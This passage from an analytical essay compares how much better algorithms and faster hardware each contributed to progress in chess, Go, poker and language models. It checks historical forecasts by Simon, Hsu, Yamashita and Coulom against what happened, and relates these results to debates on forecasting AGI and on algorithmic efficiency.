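In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues moved almost all the computation into training. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these scores. During play, the program picks the legal move that the network rates highest, without looking at any replies.

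The program reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Its strength therefore depends heavily on the opponent, and programs are probably better than people at exploiting a player that never checks its moves by searching.

Stockfish had done the search beforehand, spending 0.05 seconds on each example, or about 24 years in total on a single processor. The choice of examples also affected what the network learned. Neumann and Gros point out that it solved chess puzzles better when it was trained on all positions equally than when it was trained on them in proportion to their frequency in human games.

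Playing without search also takes considerable computation. A transformer of this size performs about 4 × 10^10 operations to rate one move, so a position with 30 legal moves takes about 1.3 × 10^12. A network of AlphaZero's size needs about 3 × 10^9 operations per chess position. AlphaZero's network could evaluate about 400 positions with the computation the transformer uses to choose a move, half as many as in one of its training searches.

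### The poker comparison

The largest figure for the value of search comes from poker. In an October 2024 TED talk, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

The claim goes back to Brown's work with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. Their program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Libratus calculated a strategy for the whole game in advance, treating similar hands and similar bets as the same to keep the calculation manageable. A larger model here means one that makes finer distinctions, not a larger neural network. Later in each hand, Libratus searched for a more precise strategy for the situation it was in.

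Brown and Sandholm tested this kind of search by measuring exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win from a strategy, in smaller versions of the game. Nobody trained a model 100,000 times as large, so the figure must come from extrapolating the relation between model size and exploitability far beyond the models they had. The figure also leaves out the computing power used by the search, which Libratus ran on a supercomputer.

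Pluribus, the successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 after about 12,400 processor-core hours of training, and it needed only 28 cores during play. Libratus had used millions of core hours for training. A new form of search that looks only a limited distance ahead made much of this reduction possible. But the two programs played different games, so the ratio of their training compute doesn't measure how much computing power the new search saves.

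## Forecasts based on hardware, checked against what happened

Long before computers beat the best human players at chess and Go, researchers tried to predict when they would. If a forecast assumes only faster hardware and the computer wins earlier than predicted, the difference is a rough measure of what better methods contributed. Most forecasters, however, also counted on more money, better programs or both.

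### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he based this on what programs could already do and how fast research was progressing, and did not mention any trend in hardware. It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In Rapaport and Simon's e-mail exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

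A chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives an idea of how much Simon expected from research. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) plotted the rating of the best chess machines, which rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He attributed the rise to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. He estimated that computing power doubled every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, a 32-fold increase in ten years. If champion-level chess required ten million times as much search, better methods and higher spending would have had to supply the remaining factor of about 300,000 by 1967.

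Moravec used his chart, which is not itself a forecast because it includes the 1997 result, to argue that machines reached the champion's level when their processing power reached about a thirtieth of a human brain's. He put Deep Blue's processing power at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. In the *Measuring hardware overhang* experiment, Stockfish 8 needed only about 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's rating, or 44,000 times less. A hardware chart can therefore be used to date champion-level chess only if the method stays the same.

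Ken Thompson's estimate assumed a particular method. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he recalled that Belle searched eight plies easily and probably played at a strength of about 2,300. In the early 1980s he had roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title, though it might not win. He knew that the gain from each extra ply would eventually shrink, but he couldn't tell at what depth.

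He gave a depth but no date, though a date can be estimated from hardware trends. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, searching 12 plies instead of eight requires a computer about 1,300 times faster, which is just over ten doublings of speed. Starting in 1983, those doublings would take until about 1998 at 18 months each, or about 2004 at two years each. For 13 plies, the dates are 2002 and 2009.

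Deep Blue typically searched 12 plies and won narrowly, so Thompson's estimate of the depth was very good. It also compares well with Gillogly's (1981) estimate in *Limitations of brute-force programs*, which put the theoretical limit for his own chess program at about 13 plies, using some 400,000 processors. Deep Blue came within a ply of that depth with 480 chess chips.

Thompson's depth agrees with the 1997 result, but this doesn't show that faster hardware was enough. Hsu recalls in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue was about that much faster, but it also had a better evaluation function and searched critical lines far beyond 12 plies. Without these improvements, a faster Belle might have needed more depth to win.

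Hsu's team made a more explicit hardware forecast before building Deep Blue. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a strength of about 2,600. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) described a planned successor that would examine a billion positions per second. Each extra ply takes six times the work, so the added speed would allow the machine to search about four plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, the team projected a gain of 800 points, to a rating of 3,400, which was 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it might win as soon as 1992.

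Deep Blue won five years later than forecast, searching 200 million positions per second instead of a billion. The same calculation for the lower speed gives about three extra plies and a rating of about 3,220. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,960 on the scale the team used. Six games are too few to measure the 260-point shortfall well. But diminishing returns would produce a shortfall, whereas the improvements in Deep Blue's evaluation should have pushed its rating above the figure for speed alone.

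### Hsu's plan for Go

In 2007 Hsu predicted in IEEE Spectrum that a machine able to beat the best Go players could be built within ten years, using the brute-force approach of Deep Blue. He started from Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second and multiplied by three gains of at least 100 each:

- A single chip made with newer technology and a better design could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
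- Putting 480 of these chips into one machine would give at least another factor of 100, after losses from sharing the work.
- Ten years of Moore's law would add a third factor of 100.

Together these gains multiply speed by a million, to 200 trillion positions per second, which Hsu cautiously gave as more than 100 trillion. Only the third gain comes from waiting for better chips. The second comes from buying more chips, and the first comes partly from designing a chip for this one purpose. A hundredfold gain in ten years requires a doubling every 18 months. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* summarizes Hsu's argument with a doubling every two years, which would make the third factor only 32.

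Hsu needed the speed mainly for evaluation. He expected null-move pruning to keep the tree for Go no larger than Deep Blue's tree for chess. But at the end of each line, the program would have to work out which groups of stones were alive, and he estimated that this would take an extra search of 1,000 to a million positions. At the upper end, a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue could evaluate Go positions at the same rate as Deep Blue had evaluated chess positions. Hsu then assumed that the best Go players look about as far ahead as the best chess players, so that a search of the same depth would beat them.

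The estimate of a million positions also depended on a method Hsu proposed for storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a move nearby changed the situation. A typical game may have more than ten groups in danger at once, and the fate of one can affect the others. Without the method, Hsu noted, these interactions could in the worst case turn a search of a million positions into one of a million to the tenth power, or 10^60. In chess, storing results in a similar way had reduced the tree by a factor of three or four but slowed the program down by the same amount. He thought it would work much better in Go, because the board is larger and most fights don't overlap.

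The hardware in this plan would therefore have given a millionfold speedup, while the caching method would have had to reduce the computation by a factor of up to 10^54. The forecast relied much more on an untested algorithm than on faster chips, although Hsu called it brute force. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions per second would be enough with some optimization. The first two gains alone would give 2 trillion positions per second, so by that estimate a well-funded team could have designed fast enough hardware without waiting for another decade of Moore's law.

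AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) records. Both matches fell within Hsu's ten years. But AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, and Hsu had speculated that Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant role in beating the best players, according to a Wired article excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014). DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo reported that the program evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. That is around a billion times fewer than the machine Hsu had in mind would have evaluated.

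### What a correct date is worth

The accuracy of Hsu's date is weak evidence for his method. The machine was never built, so nobody knows whether 100 trillion positions per second would have been enough, or whether the caching would have worked. AlphaGo's success also doesn't prove Silver and Hassabis's claim that traditional brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go".

Hsu's forecast also implied that strong Go programs would stay out of reach of ordinary computers for many years after the first win, because champion-level play would require hundreds of custom chips. But in late 2016 Zen won an even game against Cho Chikun on one machine with four graphics processors. Hsu's reasoning gave the right year, but anyone who used it to predict how much strong Go programs would cost, or how quickly they would spread, would have been badly wrong.

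Hsu deserves credit for expecting a serious effort to succeed at Go when most people thought success was much further off. His reasoning from Deep Blue supported that confidence regardless of which method eventually won. But he was one of several forecasters who chose ten years. Simon's forecast took forty years to come true, and Rémi Coulom's took two. When people forecast the same round number so often, one of them is likely to be right by chance.

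### Yamashita and Coulom

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage, who describes the forecast, counts it as one year off. A trend in playing strength combines everything that made programs stronger, including faster chips, larger machines and new methods. A forecaster can extend it without knowing what the next method will be, by assuming that improvements will continue at about the same rate.

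The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives the kind of figures such a forecast would use. On the KGS server, Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, or one and a third ranks a year. Coulom estimated at about that time that the best programs needed five handicap stones against professionals. At Zen's pace, gaining five stones would take just under four years, so programs would play even games with professionals by about 2016.

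The trend did not continue smoothly, though. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, later plotted the best ratings from a server where programs play each other. He described slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016 with deep learning, and noted that the server was down from 2012 to 2015. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, also wrote that progress had slowed in the preceding few years. They still expected programs based on random simulations, with some added knowledge of the game, to match the best humans eventually, but gave no date. Yamashita's forecast was nearly right because a new method arrived in time to make up for the slowdown.

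Coulom made his estimate during that slow period. In March 2014 his program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional with a four-stone handicap, and a reporter asked when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. He gave no calculation. But Zen had already won with four stones in 2012, so results in such matches had barely improved in two years.

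Coulom must have been counting on better software as well as faster hardware. If speed doubles every two years, it doubles five times in ten years. By the European convention, a four-stone handicap makes up for a gap of three and a half ranks, or about 805 Elo points at 230 per rank. To close that gap alone, hardware would have had to add 161 points per doubling against people, but programs of this kind gained only 50 to 100 per doubling against other programs.

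He did not account for a sudden increase in effort or a method as powerful as AlphaGo's, but other people did consider these possibilities. According to Brundage, a group of experts on game AI had agreed about a year before AlphaGo's win that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In a comment under *The Mystery of Go*, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, though Lamb expected that this would not match the best programs.

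| Forecast | Based on | Predicted date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 (chess) | Pace of research | By 1967 | 1997 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 (chess) | Custom chips, plus planned improvements | Perhaps 1992 | 1997 |
| Hsu, 2007 (Go) | Custom chips, more of them, Moore's law, and untested caching | By 2017 | 2016 |
| Yamashita, 2011 (Go) | Past gains in strength from all causes | 2015 | 2016 |
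| Coulom, 2014 (Go) | Judgment, with no stated calculation | About 2024 | 2016 |

The actual dates are those of the matches against Kasparov and Lee Sedol, but winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) instead uses 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902 on the Swedish list, above any human rating. By that standard, Simon was off by 39 years and Hsu's team by 14.

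Brundage also made a forecast based on hardware, the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's published ratings came from games at two seconds per move. Brundage extended the relation between graphics processors and Elo to about five minutes per move and got a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. AlphaGo won four games to one, but DeepMind had improved the program since October, so the match could not show whether extra thinking time alone would have been enough to win.

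### Dating a strength without the new method

None of these forecasts directly shows whether better algorithms brought a given strength sooner, because none held the method fixed. A counterfactual calculation can show this by comparing two dates. The first is when a program actually reached a chosen strength. The second requires finding how much computing power an older method would need to reach that strength, then estimating when hardware of the same price would provide it. The difference between the dates is the time the new method saved.

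In very fast chess games, Stockfish 3, from 2013, would need about 32 times the computing power of a good 2021 home computer to match Stockfish 13 running on that computer. That is five doublings. Home processors had been doubling in speed about every 2.7 years, so if nobody had improved the program since 2013, a home computer fast enough to reach that strength would arrive in about 2034. If speed doubles every two years instead, the date is 2031.

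The multiplier could also be as low as 20 or as high as 50, which widens the range to 2030–2036. The new methods made this strength available roughly 9 to 15 years earlier. This assumes that home computers keep getting faster at one of these rates, that buyers spend the same amount, and that the old program can use the additional speed, which may come from more processor cores. The multiplier comes directly from matches, so the calculation doesn't depend on Elo points.

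In 2016, AlphaGo reached the strength needed for an even game of Go with a top professional. Nobody has measured how much computing power the old method, Monte Carlo tree search without deep neural networks, would need to reach that strength, so the estimate has to go through Elo points. If Crazy Stone, which used the old method, showed its true level when it won with a four-stone handicap in 2014, the gap is the same 805 points. This is uncertain, because it was one game and Crazy Stone lost with three stones the following year. The dates when the old method would close the gap depend on how many points each doubling of computing power adds against people and how long a doubling takes.

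| Gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 18 months | Date, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Elo | 8 | 2026 | 2030 |
| 50 Elo | 16 | 2038 | 2046 |
| Shrinks towards zero | No finite number | Never | Never |

In the first two rows, AlphaGo's methods saved between 10 and 30 years. But the last row may be closest to the truth. Monte Carlo programs misjudged some kinds of position however many playouts they ran, and around 2012 Coulom doubted that even a million times the computing power would bring Crazy Stone level with professionals. A millionfold increase takes 40 years at one doubling every two years, so he was in effect doubting that hardware alone would be enough by 2052. If the old method levels off below the chosen strength, there is no date to compare, so the new method's value can't be measured in years.

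Some of the time saved in Go came from Google's money and the size of DeepMind's team. But smaller teams were also making progress. In June 2016, according to computer-go.info, Zen beat a 6 dan professional who gave it two stones, while Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3 dan. Zen won an even game against Cho that November, so the smaller teams were probably only a year or two behind DeepMind. Most of the ten to 30 years saved therefore seems to be due to the methods, which these teams were also adopting.

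### When the new method has to wait for hardware

The reverse calculation estimates how much earlier a program could have reached the same strength if someone had discovered the new method sooner. For chess, the estimate is at least three years, since Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a 486 computer from 1994.

In Go, discovering Monte Carlo tree search earlier might have made no difference for a long time. MoGo used the method to reach 2 kyu in 2007. If computing speed doubled every two years, the same program in 1997 would have run on computers 32 times slower, a loss of five doublings. Each doubling was worth between 0.7 of a stone and a full stone, so the program would have played at between 5 and 7 kyu. The best programs of late 1997, which used handwritten rules, stood at about 6 kyu on computer-go.info's graph. The new method would have given little or no advantage at first,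 and its developers might well have abandoned it.

AlphaGo needed modern hardware even more, because its networks had to be trained before it could play. Training took just over four weeks on 50 graphics processors. If processor speed doubled every two years, the same training on 50 processors would have taken about two and a half years in 2006 and about 80 years in 1996. A rich company could have bought more processors in 2006, but DeepMind's researchers also had to train many versions to find out what worked. Brundage's judgment that the same algorithms would probably have failed 10 or 20 years earlier is therefore convincing for 1996 and plausible for 2006. The neural networks brought the win over Lee Sedol a decade or more earlier than faster hardware alone would have with the old method, but discovering them ten years sooner might have advanced the win by only a few years.

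## What the game results can say about AI progress in general

Forecasters have used the chess results to estimate how far better software could replace hardware in AI generally. Much of this debate took place in 2021, around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.

### Forecasting AGI from computing power

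Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, was criticising a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, then projected when somebody could afford it. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years.

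Yudkowsky argued that estimates based on the brain's computing power are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. He reasoned that the computing power needed depends on the method, which nobody yet knows, and that a brain uses computation so differently from a computer that the amount it uses is a poor guide. His first example was Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

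The chess results support Yudkowsky's view that the method is important, since Stockfish 8 needed a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power to reach Kasparov's rating.

Christiano thought that software progress was more gradual, and that much of it was adaptation to bigger computers. He wanted to know whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead, so he asked what a chess team would have gained by travelling back to 1995 with 20 years of software progress. The comparison with Fritz suggested that the team would have needed only a fiftieth of the computing power. A rival with 50 times the budget could therefore have kept up, even though 20 years is a far longer lead than any real project is likely to have.

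The factor of 50 depends on the program the team brings back. Judging by EvilNalu's test of Stockfish 17.1, a team with 30 years of progress might have needed 1,000 to 1,500 times less computing power than the 1995 winner, not counting the training of Stockfish's neural network. If the team aimed at the level of 2015 instead, no rival using 1995 software could have kept up.

One commenter in the discussion accepted that programmers adapt software to hardware, but thought that better software could still change the computing power needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude. The largest multipliers from matches between old and new chess programs are around 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. But some old methods level off below the strength of new ones, as Monte Carlo Go programs without neural networks may have done. In those cases no amount of extra computing power would let the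 old method catch up, so the multiplier has no upper limit. The game results therefore can't rule out a very large effect.

### Is chess a special case?

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that chess is far from typical of AI research. The commenter argued that its long, steady record implies that progress was unusually slow and that nobody made a breakthrough. Programmers mostly accumulated narrow tricks, such as tables of openings and endings and compact ways to store positions. By contrast, the commenter said, nearly all progress in some fields came from hardware, while in others a single paper cut the computing requirement by 20 orders of magnitude. The commenter thought the results would probably be useless if Christiano had chosen chess only because it was easy to measure.

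Christiano replied that he knew of very few breakthroughs of that size on problems people already cared about. He also thought the complaint about little tricks applied equally to machine learning. He agreed that board games are a selected case, because progress on them began early thanks to an obvious way to start. But he thought the bigger difference from a field like image recognition was that chess has kept the same measure of performance, while image researchers moved on to harder tasks. Keeping the same measure makes the chess data cleaner without making chess much less useful as a comparison.

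He did not want to rely on chess alone, so he offered similar prizes for studies of number factoring. He argued that someone who learns how several fields progressed will usually predict a new one better than someone who dismisses each of them as unrepresentative. This seems right. In the six fields Grace surveyed, algorithms contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware, which gives some reason to think chess isn't an extreme case. Go also had two large breakthroughs, so the complaint about steady progress applies much more to chess than to games in general.

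Another commenter doubted that results from older programs apply to neural networks. KataGo, running on a single processor core with one playout per move, holds a rank of 5 dan on one Go server, a rank that older programs could not reach even on large clusters. The commenter attributed this mainly to hardware that had made neural networks practical. Christiano answered that the objection holds only if research on neural networks progresses differently from research on other software, and he had seen no evidence that it does.

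The rating scale is also a problem, because an Elo gap measures only how much better a program is at winning games. Christiano's proposed matches at unequal computing power would avoid much of this problem. Language models don't play each other, so researchers can't run quite the same test on them, but they can compare how much training compute two methods need to reach the same result.

### Algorithms that need scale

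In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much computing power better algorithms are worth in language models. They measured training compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Anson Ho and others had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the known improvements on small models and could explain less than a factor of 10. Because the improvements overlapped, together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate effects.

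Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The main one is the transformer, which largely replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, after 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a higher one.

Such growth follows whenever two methods improve at different rates. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. Setting the losses equal gives a compute multiplier proportional to

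C^(b/a − 1)

where C is the new method's compute. If b is a third larger than a, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the multiplier ten times as large.

On the long-run trend, a notable model in 2023 took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Extrapolated to that scale, the total gain since 2012 is a factor of about 3,360. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scales. They are the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which is the same kind of question that Neumann and Gros studied in Connect Four. For a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that hardware would provide in ten years at one doubling every two years.

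The gain at large scale divided by the gain at small scale corresponds to Christiano's measure of adaptation to hardware. This ratio is 3,360/20, or about 170, compared with 100 in his hypothetical chess example. The span of computing power also matters, so the next table shows how much each multiplier grows when the old method's computing power increases tenfold.

| Comparison | Growth of the multiplier |
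|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.3 times |
| Full search and perfectly ordered alpha-beta | 3.2 times |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 and Stockfish 17.1 | 4.6 times |

The language model figure is the least certain. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation, and LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning. The Stockfish figure is also partly a result of the old version levelling off as it approached its limit. LSTMs improved more slowly in these tests but did not level off.

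The measured pace also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. A series of ever larger transformers that use a method called mixture of experts appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A chess historian would likewise measure different rates of progress with Rebel as the baseline than with Stockfish 3.

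### Why the methods favour large computers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers two explanations for the link between algorithms and scale. Good algorithms may simply need a lot of compute. In an extreme version, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until T catches up. Alternatively, developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they knew they would soon have larger ones.

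The second explanation closely resembles adaptation to hardware in chess. If compute stopped growing, progress in algorithms would slow sharply under the first explanation. Under the second, researchers could turn to methods for computers of a fixed size, though there is little evidence of how much improvement they would find. Later versions of Stockfish are much stronger than earlier ones on very slow machines, even though its developers did not aim at such machines.

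*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses a possible runaway process in which AI systems improve AI software while hardware stays nearly constant. Judging whether this could happen requires knowing how much new algorithms help without extra compute. Davidson proposes two calculations, illustrated with invented numbers, that correspond closely to Christiano's two chess matches.

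Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain from better algorithms is a factor of 3.3. But if the company uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5. Davidson expects the two figures to be close in practice, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months. Chess comparisons over 20 years leave much more room for algorithms to adapt to faster hardware, since computers become about a thousand times as fast over that time.

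### Rates of progress compared

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain from algorithms in nearly the same way as Elo points are converted to doublings of compute. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Within each of Meta's Llama families, where models share algorithms and data, they found that doubling the training compute adds about 0.116 points. Among leading models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year, which is equivalent to 2.6 doublings of training compute, or about six times as much.

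This result has the same weakness as the chess conversions, because it depends heavily on the value of a doubling. The three Llama families gave different values, and the range for the yearly gain runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it varies with scale.

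| Old and new methods | Doublings per year from better software |
|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) to Stockfish 8 (2016) | 0.3 |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) to Stockfish 13 (2021) | 0.6 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) to Stockfish 17 (2024) | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, small training runs | 0.4 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.1 |
| Recent leading language models | 2.6 (range 0 to 5.6) |

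Hardware that doubles in speed every two years adds 0.5 doublings a year. The chess rows count computing power used during play and the others count training compute, so small differences between them mean little. Still, software for leading language models has probably improved faster than chess software did over most of its history. A forecaster who applied Christiano's factor of 50 in 20 years to language models would have greatly underestimated their software progress.

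Recent figures from AI companies support the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that were more capable than any earlier model.

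Some of Kaplan's data show why a single measure is not enough. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) after pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. Yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index that grew out of Ho and colleagues' work. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Much of o3's advantage comes from later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This training also takes compute, and o3 uses more compute on each answer, so not all of the difference is a gain from algorithms.

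### Which lessons carry over

As in games, a fixed method brings diminishing returns in AI generally, but that doesn't imply that progress as a whole will slow. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's record of 13 models since 2022. The logarithm of the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Go programs likewise improved slowly for several years before deep learning brought a big jump.

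The need for large computers during research carries over as well. A method that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, as Monte Carlo tree search probably would have on the computers of 1997. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most recent gains. One model, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes software progress proportional to

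labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute alone would then speed up progress by 37 percent, close to the 31 percent estimated for doubling the number of tests in Stockfish. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the exponents in Tadepalli's example are assumptions rather than measurements.

The very large multipliers in modern chess are a poor guide to other fields, because they arise partly from old programs levelling off in a game with fixed rules and a limit at perfect play. Loss in language models also has a floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9 for their data, but nobody knows what a model at that floor could do. Tests for language models also often become too easy within a year or two, so researchers keep replacing them. An older model may fail a new test completely, and a multiplier can't be calculated without a level of performance that both old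 and new models reach.

Language models also already help with AI research, whereas chess programs don't write better chess programs. The evaluation group METR attributed 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Chess history doesn't measure how strong this feedback could become.
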